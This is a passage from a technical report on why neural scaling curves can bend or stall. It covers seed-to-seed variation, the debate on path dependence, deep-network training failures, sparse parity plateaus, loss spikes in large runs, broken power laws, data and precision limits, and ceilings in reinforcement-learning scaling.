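The divergence went through four phases:

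- Until about step 16, all models gave nearly equal probability to every token, so they already agreed fairly well.
- By step 256, they had learned how common each token is, and their predictions became much more alike.
- Between steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use context, each in a different way, and moved apart quickly.
- After step 2,000, the larger models slowly grew more similar again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

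The loss fell throughout training, even while the models were becoming less similar. The models agreed most on frequent tokens and on words such as "the" or "of", and least on rare tokens, where the trained models disagreed more than the untrained ones. Rare tokens contribute little to the average loss, so models could differ considerably on them while their average losses still fit the scaling curve.

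Fehlauer and colleagues took their measurements on only 4,662 tokens of English text. Their seeds also include one of the two bad runs at 410 million parameters, which might make models of that size look less alike than normal runs are.

Van der Wal and colleagues found the same moderate agreement in test answers. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers, settled at about 0.5. At that level, two runs with different seeds give the same answer about 62% of the time on questions with four equally popular options.

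### Skills that some seeds learn and others miss

If runs with different seeds differ mainly on rare tokens, some runs might learn a whole skill that others miss. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training small transformers on addition, with 200 seeds at each size. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that did well on the longer numbers and a group that failed almost completely.

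An average over seeds can hide these two groups. If a fraction q of runs learns the skill and reaches accuracy a, and the rest reach accuracy b, the average is

average = q · a + (1 − q) · b

If a = 90% and b = 0, raising q from 45% to 55% raises the average from 40.5% to 49.5%, although no run scores near either value. The most common result jumps from 0 to 90%. In the addition experiment, too, the average accuracy rose fairly smoothly with model size while the most common accuracy jumped. A researcher who trains one model per size might see a sudden breakthrough or steady progress, depending on the seeds.

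Zhao and colleagues then tested a 0.5-billion-parameter pretrained language model, Qwen2.5. They made 80 versions, each with different random values in the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained them on a mixture of news text and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. When MMLU made up 5% of the training data, most versions scored near zero because they couldn't answer in the required format. At 10% MMLU, one group still scored near zero, while the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Above 20% MMLU, all versions scored around 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had no group scoring near zero at 10% MMLU.

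Across the 80 versions, the distribution of loss on MMLU questions also had more than one peak, so the two groups were not an artefact of counting answers as right or wrong. The distribution of loss on the training text had a single smooth peak. If Zhao and colleagues had looked only at that loss, the versions would have seemed to differ by ordinary noise.

Making models larger did not always remove the failures. In a third experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the two rules. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but some scored 0% because the models had learned to apply the wrong rule consistently.

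Some of these failures are not skill-level stalls in the strict sense. The addition and grammar tests used examples unlike the training data, so a network could fail them even after learning its training task perfectly. The MMLU experiment is closer to a test for stalls, because its training data included similar questions. But the 0.5-billion-parameter versions made only two passes through that data, so the failing group might have succeeded with longer training.

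Even so, a smooth scaling law could easily be compatible with two-peaked outcomes on individual skills. In an invented example, a model has 1,000 separate skills to learn, and each one it misses adds 0.0005 to its average loss. If every run learns each skill independently with a probability of one half, the missed skills add 0.25 to the loss on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.008 between runs. Two runs would typically have almost the same loss but differ on about 500 skills. Real skills probably aren't independent, which would make the losses vary more.

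### The debate on path dependence

Writers on AI alignment discuss such differences because a model's safety may depend on what it has learned internally as well as on its loss. They call the topic path dependence, which Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) define in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training. If path dependence is strong, whatever a network learns early persists and shapes the result, whereas if it is weak, later training replaces early structures and different runs end up alike. Hebbar and Hubinger are mostly agnostic about which case holds. They also ask whether differing runs spread along a continuum or fall into a few distinct clusters, and the experiments by Zhao and colleagues later found clusters for some skills.

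Several comments on the post make opposing arguments. One commenter was ready to bet that most current architectures have basically no path dependence, since training results replicate so well. Another pointed out that induction heads, attention patterns that help a model continue repeated sequences, form at about the same point in training across many models. Another comment noted that proving two runs equivalent is hard because it requires comparing them on basically all inputs.

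Another participant responded to the offered bet by arguing that replication across seeds is not enough, and gave the example of a small network that learned to separate two groups of points. The network trained for about 100 steps with an extra penalty on large parameters, then continued without it. The boundary learned under the penalty persisted for at least 5,000 more steps, although the network learned a different one when trained without the penalty from the start. Random seeds might almost never produce such a result, but a simple intervention does. The commenter who had offered the bet accepted that this could happen but preferred not to call it path dependence, because ordinary random starts would still lead to the same result.

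Another participant in the discussion suggested that path dependence is low for loss but moderate to high for particular representations and behaviours. This view fits the later experiments best. Kwok and colleagues found similar losses in networks with different internal representations, and Zhao and colleagues found that training loss had a single peak across runs while skills were divided. PolyPythias supports the claim about loss less fully, because two of its fifty runs went wrong.

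The debate extends to fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model trains further on a narrower task. In *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, Kirk (2023) argues that the largest language models stop pretraining far from convergence, so fine-tuning them with different seeds should produce models that work differently inside. He cites studies in which fine-tuned copies of BERT, an older language model, often had barriers between them, while copies of the more heavily pretrained RoBERTa did not. Kirk wrote the argument in about two hours and presents it as speculation. Results from Kwok and colleagues complicate his argument, because longer pretraining made fine-tuning more sensitive to small changes for BERT on some tasks and for OLMo on mathematics problems.

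### Repeats at larger scale

All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones forecasters care about. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of larger runs from 2024, in which Madaan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with ten different seeds, on 210 billion tokens each time. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, each run took about 9 × 10^21 operations. GPT-3 used roughly 35 times as much in 2020. Marin's Delphi experiment ran three seeds at 10^22 operations, a similar scale to the Llama runs, but even three successful runs would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%.

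No developer is known to have repeated a frontier run just to compare seeds, and the cost makes it unlikely that one will. Forecasters therefore have to extrapolate the failure rate from small models. The only two failures in PolyPythias occurred at its largest model size.

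## Experiments in which training stalled or the curve bent

A training method can work well up to some size and then fail for every seed beyond it. Repeating runs at one size can't reveal this failure if all the repeats fall short together. Researchers usually discover it when a larger network does worse than a smaller one, or no better. Optimization was the cause in some of the known cases, but in others the curve bent for reasons that have little to do with how well training searches for a solution.

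### Deeper networks with higher training error

The clearest case comes from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), in which He, Zhang and colleagues trained "plain" networks of 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The 56-layer network made more errors on the training images than the 20-layer network. Overfitting can't explain this, because an overfitted network does well on its training data and badly on new images.

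A lack of capacity can't explain the 56-layer network's higher error either. Inserting 36 layers that pass their input on unchanged would turn the trained 20-layer network into a 56-layer network with the same error. So the deeper network has a solution at least that good, but training did not find it.

He and colleagues saw the same pattern on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. These are the error rates on images held out from training:

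| Layers | Plain network | Network with shortcut connections |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

One possible cause was vanishing gradients, where the training signal shrinks towards zero as it passes back through the layers. Kaiming He and colleagues thought this unlikely, because their plain networks used normalization and the gradients had healthy sizes. They conjectured instead that very deep plain networks converge extremely slowly. Training for three times as many steps did not remove the problem, so it counts as a stall for practical purposes, although nobody showed that the networks were in a local minimum.

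Their remedy was the shortcut connection, which adds the input of a small group of layers to its output:

y = F(x) + x

Here x is the input and F is what the layers compute. To pass x on unchanged, plain layers have to learn to copy it, whereas layers with a shortcut only have to make F zero. The shortcuts in the ImageNet comparison added no parameters. On CIFAR-10, the test error of networks with shortcuts fell from 8.75% at 20 layers to 6.43% at 110 layers, while a plain 110-layer network had an error above 60%. A 1,202-layer network with shortcuts reached a training error below 0.1% but a test error of 7.93%, which He and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

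A forecaster who looked only at plain networks would have concluded that extra depth had stopped helping, which was true of that design but not of depth in general. Someone who extrapolated the gains from shallow networks would also have been wrong until the design changed.

*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) repeated the comparison with simplified networks and ten random starts for each type. Going from 32 to 44 layers raised the average training loss from 0.13 to 0.46 in plain networks and by less, from 0.055 to 0.083, in networks with shortcuts. With ten starts for each type, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. However, the 44-layer plain network would train only with a tenth of the usual learning rate, and all the networks had the same number of passes through the data, so part of its higher loss may be due to slow progress.

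### Sparse parity: a long plateau and a sudden drop

In a sparse parity task, the input is a list of n random bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network isn't told which k bits matter. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible choices. The difficulty is in searching for the right one, since very little data is enough in principle to identify it. With 25 random examples, the chance that even one wrong choice fits them all is below 0.1%.

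*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) explains that in the three-bit case, flipping any relevant bit flips the label, yet no single bit helps predict it. Knowing two of the three doesn't help either, because the third is equally likely to be +1 or −1. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) states the general rule that the product of any wrong set of bits has zero correlation with the label, even if the set is almost right. A learner that guesses sets therefore can't tell when it is close.

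The gradient has nearly the same problem. Take a single unit with output σ(w·x), where w is its list of weights, and a loss of −y·σ(w·x), where y is the label. The slope for weight i is

∂L/∂w_i = −average of [y · x_i · σ′(w·x)]

Multiplying a bit by itself gives 1, so y · x_i is the product of the other k − 1 relevant bits if bit i is relevant, and a product of k + 1 bits if it isn't. The slope measures how strongly σ′, the unit's sensitivity to its input, correlates with that product. For a linear unit, σ′ is constant, so every slope is exactly zero when k is 2 or more.

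For other units the correlation is small but not zero. If σ′ stays between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all possible products add up to at most 1. There are 1,225 products of two bits out of 50, so a typical correlation with one of them is at most 1/35. For products of four bits the limit is about 1/480. With three relevant bits, the gradient can therefore be somewhat larger for the relevant weights than for the others. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap and show that stochastic gradient descent gradually amplifies it.

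Distinguishing a signal of 1/35 from sampling noise takes roughly 1,225 examples, and that number grows about as n^(k−1) when k of the n bits are relevant. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks need at least on the order of n^(k−1) training steps. For n = 50, this gives 50 steps for two relevant bits, 2,500 for three and 125,000 for four, each multiplied by an unknown constant. Reinforcement learning has a related difficulty when a model almost never earns a reward.

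A simplified calculation shows why the loss then drops suddenly. Suppose that a network has already found the three relevant bits and only has to raise three equal weights w, whose product multiplies the right answer. The loss is (1 − w³)². While w is small, its rate of growth is about w² in suitable units, so

w ≈ 1/(100 − t) if w starts at 0.01

At time 50 each weight has doubled to 0.02, and at time 90 it is 0.1, but the loss has fallen only from 1 to 0.998. By time 101 the loss is below 0.01. The same drop in loss takes about 6 units of time with two relevant bits and about 5,000 with four. The weights grow throughout, but their product stays tiny until all of them are fairly large.

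Barak and colleagues observed such plateaus in nearly all the networks they tried, including small transformers. The inputs had up to 30 bits, of which two to four were relevant. Each type of network solved every version of the task within 100,000 steps in at least 20% of 25 trials, using the best of four learning rates. In a million trials, no run finished much earlier than the median. A random search is most likely to succeed right at the start, so training wasn't just guessing until it hit the answer. On larger problems, the time needed grew faster than results on the small ones had suggested.

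A run that lasts long enough escapes this plateau, so it has not stalled by the definition used here. If the training budget runs out first, the run has in practice stalled on that skill. Plateaus may last longer in language models than in these experiments, because a rare skill affects only a small share of a language model's training tokens.

In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) show that such difficulty doesn't require bad local minima. They studied tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs through a tree of multiplications and can represent parity. They proved that, whenever a perfect solution exists, every local minimum with the smallest possible parameters is a global one. They also proved that from any worse point, a path leads to lower loss without ever going uphill. Yet an older theorem implies that gradient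 descent can't learn parities of an unknown subset of bits in a reasonable number of steps.

They identify extremely flat saddle points as the obstacle. Near a half-learned parity of n bits, any drop in the loss scales as the distance moved raised to a power of at least n/2. With n = 20, a move of 0.1 changes the loss by roughly 10^(−10). Tree tensor networks are much simpler than language models, and parity is a worst case.

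### Delayed generalization and loss of plasticity

A network can also fit its training examples long before it does well on new ones, which is called grokking. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) reproduces it on sparse parity with a fixed set of training examples. Under ordinary gradient descent, the test error could stay on a plateau for an arbitrarily long time before it fell. A modified update rule, which makes training progress equally fast along the main directions of the gradient, shortened the plateau, so the plateau's length depends on the optimizer as well as the task.

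Grokking is a poor example of training getting stuck, because the training loss may already be close to its lowest value. It also matters less for language models, which read most of their text only once.

Loss of plasticity is closer to a true stall. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on a long sequence of tasks, each requiring them to tell two new classes apart. Accuracy was as high as 89% on early tasks and fell to 77% by the two-thousandth, about what a linear model achieves. The networks became worse at learning as they trained on more tasks. Regularly resetting a small share of little-used units prevented this decline. Language model pretraining mixes its data instead of presenting one task after another, so the result may not carry over directly.

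### Spikes and restarts in large runs

Google's 2022 PaLM paper reports about twenty loss spikes in the training of its largest model, which had 540 billion parameters. The spikes came at irregular intervals, some of them late in training, and the smaller PaLM models had none. Each time, the team restarted from a checkpoint roughly 100 steps before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data. When they started from a different checkpoint and trained on the batches around a spike, the loss did not spike. The spikes therefore came from particular batches combined with particular parameter values, not from the data alone.

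Meta's report on OPT-175B, from the same year, describes at least 35 manual restarts in two months, with hardware failures as a major cause. The loss also diverged several times, and the engineers got the run to continue by lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier checkpoint. Nobody knows what either model's final loss would have been without these repairs.

By 2025 some developers could prevent spikes instead of repairing them. Moonshot AI reported that it trained Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. It used the Muon optimizer, which had let attention scores grow beyond 1,000 in a smaller test model. Scores that large can make training unstable, so Moonshot checked the largest score in each attention head and, whenever it exceeded 100, shrank the two sets of weights that produce it. For example, if the largest score is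 400, halving both sets of weights brings it down to 100.

Open projects still reported faults, including the unstable Marin run and the numerical error in Celerity described earlier.

The individual runs behind smooth scaling curves needed engineering, and the PaLM case suggests that larger runs need more of it. Anyone who forecasts from a curve is therefore assuming that someone will watch the next run and repair it where necessary. The power law looks more like a discovery than a product of engineering, because engineers don't choose the exponent, and different designs often produce similar ones.

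### A power law that stops at twelve layers

A recent study in physics found a power law and then a point where it fails. Rende, Sinibaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Neural-Network Quantum States*, trained transformers to represent the ground state, or state of lowest energy, of quantum magnets on grids of up to 20 × 20 sites. They measured accuracy with the V-score:

V = N · (⟨H²⟩ − ⟨H⟩²) / ⟨H⟩²

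N is the number of sites, H is the energy operator and the angle brackets denote averages over the network's state. The exact ground state has a V-score of zero. This makes the test unusually clean, because irreducible loss can't explain a flattening curve.

For networks of two to eight layers, the V-score fell as a power of training compute. The exponent ranged from 1.29 for the easiest magnet to 0.40 for the hardest, so ten times the compute cut the score by 95% for the easiest and 60% for the hardest. Rende and colleagues also trained networks of up to 20 layers on one of the magnets, which had an exponent of 0.86. Its V-score began to level off beyond 12 layers, whereas the power law implies a drop of about 36% from 12 to 20 layers.

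They considered three explanations for the levelling off: limits of the architecture, too few random samples per training step, and the optimizer. Raising the number of samples from 16,384 to 20,480 didn't prevent it. They therefore expect the optimizer to be the main cause, and suggest that it may not find good enough minima for very large networks.

This is plausible but unproven. Increasing the number of samples by 25% is a weak test, because it reduces the sampling noise by only about 11%. Every main run lasted 10,000 steps, and deeper networks may need more. Training the 20-layer network for longer, or with a different optimizer, would be more informative. If either run reached a lower V-score, the earlier result would have been a failure of optimization.

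The smooth part of the curve can also hide failed runs, because Rende and colleagues trained each network with three seeds and plotted only the best run. They said they did this to reduce the influence of outliers "that fail to converge to a competitive minimum". If a fifth of all runs failed in this way, fewer than one plotted point in a hundred would come from a failed run.

According to the researchers' power law, a network of about 40 layers would match the best score they obtained by building the magnet's symmetries into a shallower network. They don't recommend trying it, because training stops following the law well before that depth.

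### Broken power laws

A curve with a bend needs a formula with more than one slope. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed one that joins several power laws smoothly. With a single break it is

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here y is the loss or another measure of performance, x is the scale (compute, data or model size), and a corresponds to the irreducible loss. The break is at x = d. Far below it, the large bracket is close to 1, and y − a falls with exponent c₀. Far above it, the bracket is close to (x/d)^(−c₁), so the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. The curve is therefore steeper above the break if c₁ is positive and flatter if c₁ is negative. The change is gradual when f is large and a sharp corner when f is small.

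Caballero and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to small runs and using it to predict larger ones. It gave the best predictions for 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks in an existing benchmark. No rival formula was best on more than 14% of either. With enough breaks, the formula can fit almost any smooth curve, so only its predictions of larger runs count as evidence for it.

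Even this formula can't predict a sharp break that lies well beyond the data. Take c₀ = 0.05, c₁ = −0.05 and f = 0.1, which describe a loss that stops improving at scale d. At half that scale, the reducible loss is only 0.0005% higher than it would be without a break, which is far less than the ordinary differences between seeds. Measurements below d therefore couldn't show whether a fit with the break or one without it was right. At a hundred times d, the reducible loss is 26% higher than the old trend predicts. A gradual break is detectable earlier. With f = 2, the reducible loss is more than 5% higher at half the scale of the break than it would be without one.

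Caballero and colleagues showed the limit on a real task, training a small transformer to add four-digit numbers. Performance improved much faster once the training set exceeded about 415 examples. Although they averaged over more than a thousand seeds at each size, they could predict the rest of the curve only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. They still needed points up to about 415 when they replaced the measurements with noise-free values from the formula itself, so noise was not the only obstacle.

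That break was an improvement, but the formula describes only the shape of a curve, not its cause. The same equation can fit the effects of a stalled optimizer, a shortage of data or a skill learned suddenly. The follow-up paper *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes extrapolations from such fits as inherently uncertain and criticizes methods that give a single best curve. A range of forecasts shows that uncertainty, but it will include an unseen sharp break only if the forecaster assumed beforehand that one was possible.

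### Limits of data and numerical precision

If a model runs out of new data, the curve can bend even though training works perfectly well. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, separate the number of examples a model has seen, T, from the number of different examples available, D. Their formula for the loss on held-out data is

L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c · N^γ/D^δ

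E is the irreducible loss, L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and N is the number of parameters. The three parts of h represent too few parameters, too little training, and overfitting. When h is small and every example is new, the formula behaves much like the Chinchilla formula.

If training continues for a very long time, the middle term vanishes. The remaining two pull in opposite directions as N grows, and setting the slope of h to zero gives the best model size:

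N* = (α · a · D^δ / (γ · c))^(1/(α+γ))

Beyond N*, a larger model does worse on new data, no matter how much compute it gets. In experiments with 60,000 images of handwritten digits, Bryant and Liu found this turning point at about 250,000 parameters. The Chinchilla formula can't produce such a turning point, because the loss it predicts always falls as N increases.

Bryant and Liu's formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 extrapolation tests, which included published language-model data. However, it always allows exactly one turning point, which is questionable. Caballero and colleagues fitted examples of double descent, in which the test loss rises with model size and then falls again. Bryant and Liu use the lowest held-out loss reached at any time during training, which may hide some of these rises.

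A data shortage shows up as a growing gap between the loss on training data and the loss on new data. The forecaster's curve flattens, but this is not a stall in the sense used here, because the optimizer is still lowering the training loss.

Low numerical precision can stall training even when there is no local minimum nearby. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in training, represents numbers between 1 and 2 in steps of about 0.0078. If a parameter equals 1 and the optimizer adds 0.001 at each step, the result rounds back to 1 every time, so the parameter never changes even though moving it would reduce the loss. Developers usually avoid this by applying the updates to a more precise copy of the parameters.

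In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found that training with fewer bits acts much like reducing the number of parameters. The loss is higher but still follows a smooth curve. They also found that rounding a finished model to fewer bits does more harm the more data the model was trained on. Past some point, additional training data can make the rounded model worse.

### Conditions for scaling to work

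The 2026 practitioner's essay that described scaling as a regime gives five conditions for staying in it. The cases above fit into its list quite well:

- **An objective that can't run out.** Predicting the next token keeps rewarding a better model of the text. A classifier, by contrast, can become accurate by using only a small part of the information in its inputs.
- **Data with the right kind of complexity.** If the data is too simple, the model soon learns all of it, and if it is mostly noise there is nothing more to learn. Rare patterns also have to recur often enough, and in varied forms.
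- **An architecture that can express the solution and pass signals reliably.** The plain 56-layer network met the first half of this condition but not the second.
- **A stable optimizer with suitable settings.** This may be where the deep quantum-state networks fell short.
- **Adequate computing systems and correct code.** Celerity's numerical error broke this condition.

The essay adds that even current transformers seem to lose plasticity during long training, and that making them larger only delays the loss. It also says developers have partly avoided the problem of depth by using fewer layers. Llama 3's largest version has 126, while the newer DeepSeek-V4 has 61 and Kimi K3 has 93.

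The list of conditions is more useful for finding out what went wrong than for forecasting, because whenever a curve bends, someone can say afterwards that one of the conditions failed. To make a prediction, a developer has to check them before the large run. Signal sizes and learning rates are easy to check on a series of smaller models, but these checks may all miss a subtle leak in the code that only a large model can exploit.

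Each cause of a bend has a characteristic sign that further measurements can reveal.

| Cause of the bend | Typical sign | Does it count as a stall? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer failure | A larger network has a higher training loss than a smaller one, or another optimizer does better with the same network and data | Yes, if longer training doesn't help |
| Instability | Sudden jumps in the loss, often with fast-growing gradients or attention scores | Only if the run doesn't recover by itself |
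| Too little new data | The training loss keeps falling while the loss on new data levels off or rises | No |
| Low numerical precision | Parameters stop changing although the gradient isn't zero, or the loss improves when the run continues with more bits | Yes, if rounding cancels the updates; no, if it only reduces capacity |
| Settings not adjusted to size | The gap between actual and predicted loss grows with model size, and retuning closes it | Yes, unless training longer also closes the gap |
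| Saturation | Different seeds, optimizers and settings all level off at the same loss | No, if the network can't represent anything better; a shortfall shared by all known methods would look the same |

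## Whether reinforcement learning improves as predictably

Most of the curves discussed so far describe pretraining, in which a model learns from existing text. Recent language models also go through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and a checker, often a simple program, rewards the attempts that succeed. Many of the latest gains in mathematics and programming come from this stage, so forecasters need to know whether RL also follows a smooth curve and whether it stalls more easily than pretraining.

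### Learning from the model's own attempts

In pretraining, every token shows the model what the right prediction was. In RL, a model may write thousands of tokens and then receive a single reward, for example +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. The model also produces its own training data, so each update changes the attempts it will learn from next.

Many developers use a method called GRPO or a variant of it. The model writes a group of G attempts at each problem, and the method compares each attempt's reward r with the group's average:

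advantage of attempt i = r_i − average of (r_1, …, r_G)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt at a problem fails, or every attempt succeeds, all the advantages are zero and the problem adds nothing to the gradient.

Suppose that a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and makes 16 attempts. The chance that all of them fail is

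0.999^16 ≈ 0.984

About 98% of such problems therefore yield no correct answers to learn from. The model would need about 693 attempts per problem for a 50% chance of at least one correct answer.

A simplified calculation shows how strongly the starting point matters. If a single parameter θ sets the chance of success, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the average reward has a slope of p(1 − p), and gradient ascent raises p at the rate p²(1 − p)². While p is small, this gives

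p ≈ 1/(1000 − t) if p starts at 0.1%

After 500 units of time, p has only doubled, and after 900 it is 1%. It then rises quickly, much like the sudden drops in loss on supervised tasks.

| Chance of success per attempt | Problems with both right and wrong answers among 16 attempts | Time needed to reach a 50% chance (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1,013 |
| 1% | 15% | 108 |
| 10% | 81% | 13 |

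In this calculation, the average slope is never zero, so no local minimum blocks the model. But real training has to estimate the slope from samples, and nearly all the samples look the same. As with sparse parity, the training budget may run out before the model gets past the flat stretch.

### Loss of variety

RL can also stall after a good start. The approach a model already uses most often earns the most rewards, so training tends to make the model use it even more and try others less. In the extreme case, the model writes 16 nearly identical attempts that all get the same reward, so the training signal disappears again.

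One way to detect the loss is to compare Pass@1, the chance of success on a single attempt, with Pass@N, the share of problems solved at least once in N attempts. For example, a model might start with a 1% chance per attempt of solving each of 100 problems, and after RL always solve 50 of them and never the others. Pass@1 would rise from 1% to 50%, but Pass@1024 would fall from almost 100% to 50%.

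In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on 48,000 mathematics problems and found milder versions of this pattern. Most often Pass@1 rose and Pass@1024 fell, especially on mathematics tests. But on BoxNet, a task Qwen rarely solved before training, Qwen's Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

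They also sorted the Qwen model's solutions to 240 questions by strategy, using 16 answers per question. After RL, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to tell whether RL created these strategies or only made rare ones more common.

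Some developers try to preserve variety by adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Others loosen the limit on how much a single update can raise a token's probability, so that rare tokens can gain more probability at each step.

A run can go well even as the model's outputs become less varied. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) measured entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on a few continuations, and found that it fell in all their experiments. Two runs with different batch sizes had almost the same entropy at each step, but the one with the larger batch did much better on other tests.

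### Remedies for a missing signal

The usual remedies are easier problems, partial credit and a stronger starting model. They might help when, for example, a problem has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, so that it solves the whole problem on about 0.1% of attempts. If the model is given the first five steps, it succeeds 3% of the time, and about 40% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. If the checker instead rewards each correct step, half of all attempts earn something for the first step, so nearly every group contains attempts with different rewards.

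The evidence that easier problems help is mostly about training speed. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists the order of problems among the choices that mainly change how efficiently training approaches its limit. Khatri's team tested a related idea by permanently dropping any problem the model solved at least 90% of the time. This run reached a higher final pass rate than one that kept sampling all problems equally, presumably because less compute went to problems from which the model had nothing left to learn.

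Partial credit can direct training towards the wrong skill. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, found an example in Craftax, a computer game that rewards many separate achievements. Their agents first learned to defeat enemies. When they later learned to enter the dungeon, which earns more reward, they stopped fighting, although fighting still earned rewards. During this switch a smaller network outperformed a larger one with the same compute, and the larger one regained its lead only with more training. The researchers conjecture that the cause is "Ray interference", in which one source of reward suppresses learning from another. These were small game-playing networks, so the result shows a risk of partial credit rather than its usual effect on language models.

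There is better evidence that starting from a stronger model helps. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a larger mixture-of-experts model surpassed the final performance of an 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the RL compute. Their models had also trained on worked solutions before RL began, as is common, so the curves describe models that could already solve some of the problems. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) treats the highest performance RL can reach as dependent on this supervised stage. It calls the gap between that limit and the model's performance before RL the model's "plasticity". A better start can therefore leave less room for improvement if it doesn't also raise the limit.

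### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri's team spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor working for an hour) on RL experiments, mostly with the 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. Every 100 steps they measured the pass rate, the share of correct attempts, on 1,000 problems held out from training. Instead of a power law, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

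R is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

When compute is much larger than C_mid, the formula approaches a power law:

R(C) ≈ A − D/C^B, with D = (A − R₀) · C_mid^B

Pretraining also has a limit, the irreducible loss, but it is much harder to approach because halving the reducible loss can take about a million times the compute. In the largest RL run, the exponent B was 1.70, so halving the remaining gap to the ceiling took only 2^(1/1.70), or about 1.5, times the compute. An RL run can therefore achieve most of its possible improvement within an ordinary compute budget, and a smooth fit can predict that it will soon stop improving.

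The ceiling depends on the training recipe as well as the model, as these fitted values show:

| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Batch size from 768 to 2,048 | 0.61 | 0.645 |
| Length limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | 0.61 | 0.645 |
| Larger mixture-of-experts model | 0.61 | 0.71 |

Two newer formulas for the training loss, GSPO and CISPO, also gave a clearly higher ceiling than DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO. How the researchers averaged the loss over attempts, normalized the advantages or penalized long answers mostly affected speed. Changing the number of attempts per problem while keeping the total batch fixed had little effect on either the ceiling or the speed.

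In the first row of the table, training levelled off at 0.52, and more compute would not have raised it, although the same network could reach 0.61. The cause was rounding errors, which made the program that generates the network's answers and the program that trains on them disagree about token probabilities. The fitted curve would not show this shortfall, just as it would not show the shared shortfalls in pretraining.

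However, design choices don't divide neatly into those that change the ceiling and those that change the speed. When the researchers removed one component at a time from their finished recipe, ScaleRL, nearly all versions had about the same ceiling. Returning to DAPO's loss mainly slowed training, lowering B from 2.01 to 1.77. Some components therefore seem to matter most when other parts of the recipe are weak.

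Early results can also make the worse recipe look better. ScaleRL made half its gain after about 2,500 GPU-hours with the smaller batch, compared with 10,900 with the larger batch. A developer who compared them early would probably have chosen the smaller batch, even though it has the lower ceiling.

### How well early training predicts later results

The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to its first half gave a ceiling of 0.645 for the pass rate, which levelled off at about 0.65. For the mixture-of-experts model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted results up to 45,000. A power law fitted to the first half of the largest run gave a ceiling of 1.0, which is clearly wrong. Leaving out more of the early data lowered it to 0.74.

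The S-shaped forecast was accurate, but predicting this run wasn't a very demanding test. The forecast's constants imply that the run had made 93% of its possible gain by the halfway point and 98% by the end, so the second half could add at most about 0.03 to the pass rate. Three independent runs of ScaleRL gave ceilings that differed by about half that amount.

The good fits also apply only to recipes that stayed stable. The baseline recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours and a version of GRPO after about 6,000. Training often became unstable when 10–15% of answers exceeded the length limit, and performance didn't recover without intervention. Several runs with GSPO diverged partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter model but repeatedly failed for the larger one.

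Three successful seeds provide little evidence of how often such failures occur, and there is reason to expect more variation in RL than in pretraining. If a batch contains 48 problems with 16 attempts each, and every attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, about 46% of batches would contain no correct answer, so when learning starts depends on luck. A seed with early successes then produces better data for its next updates.

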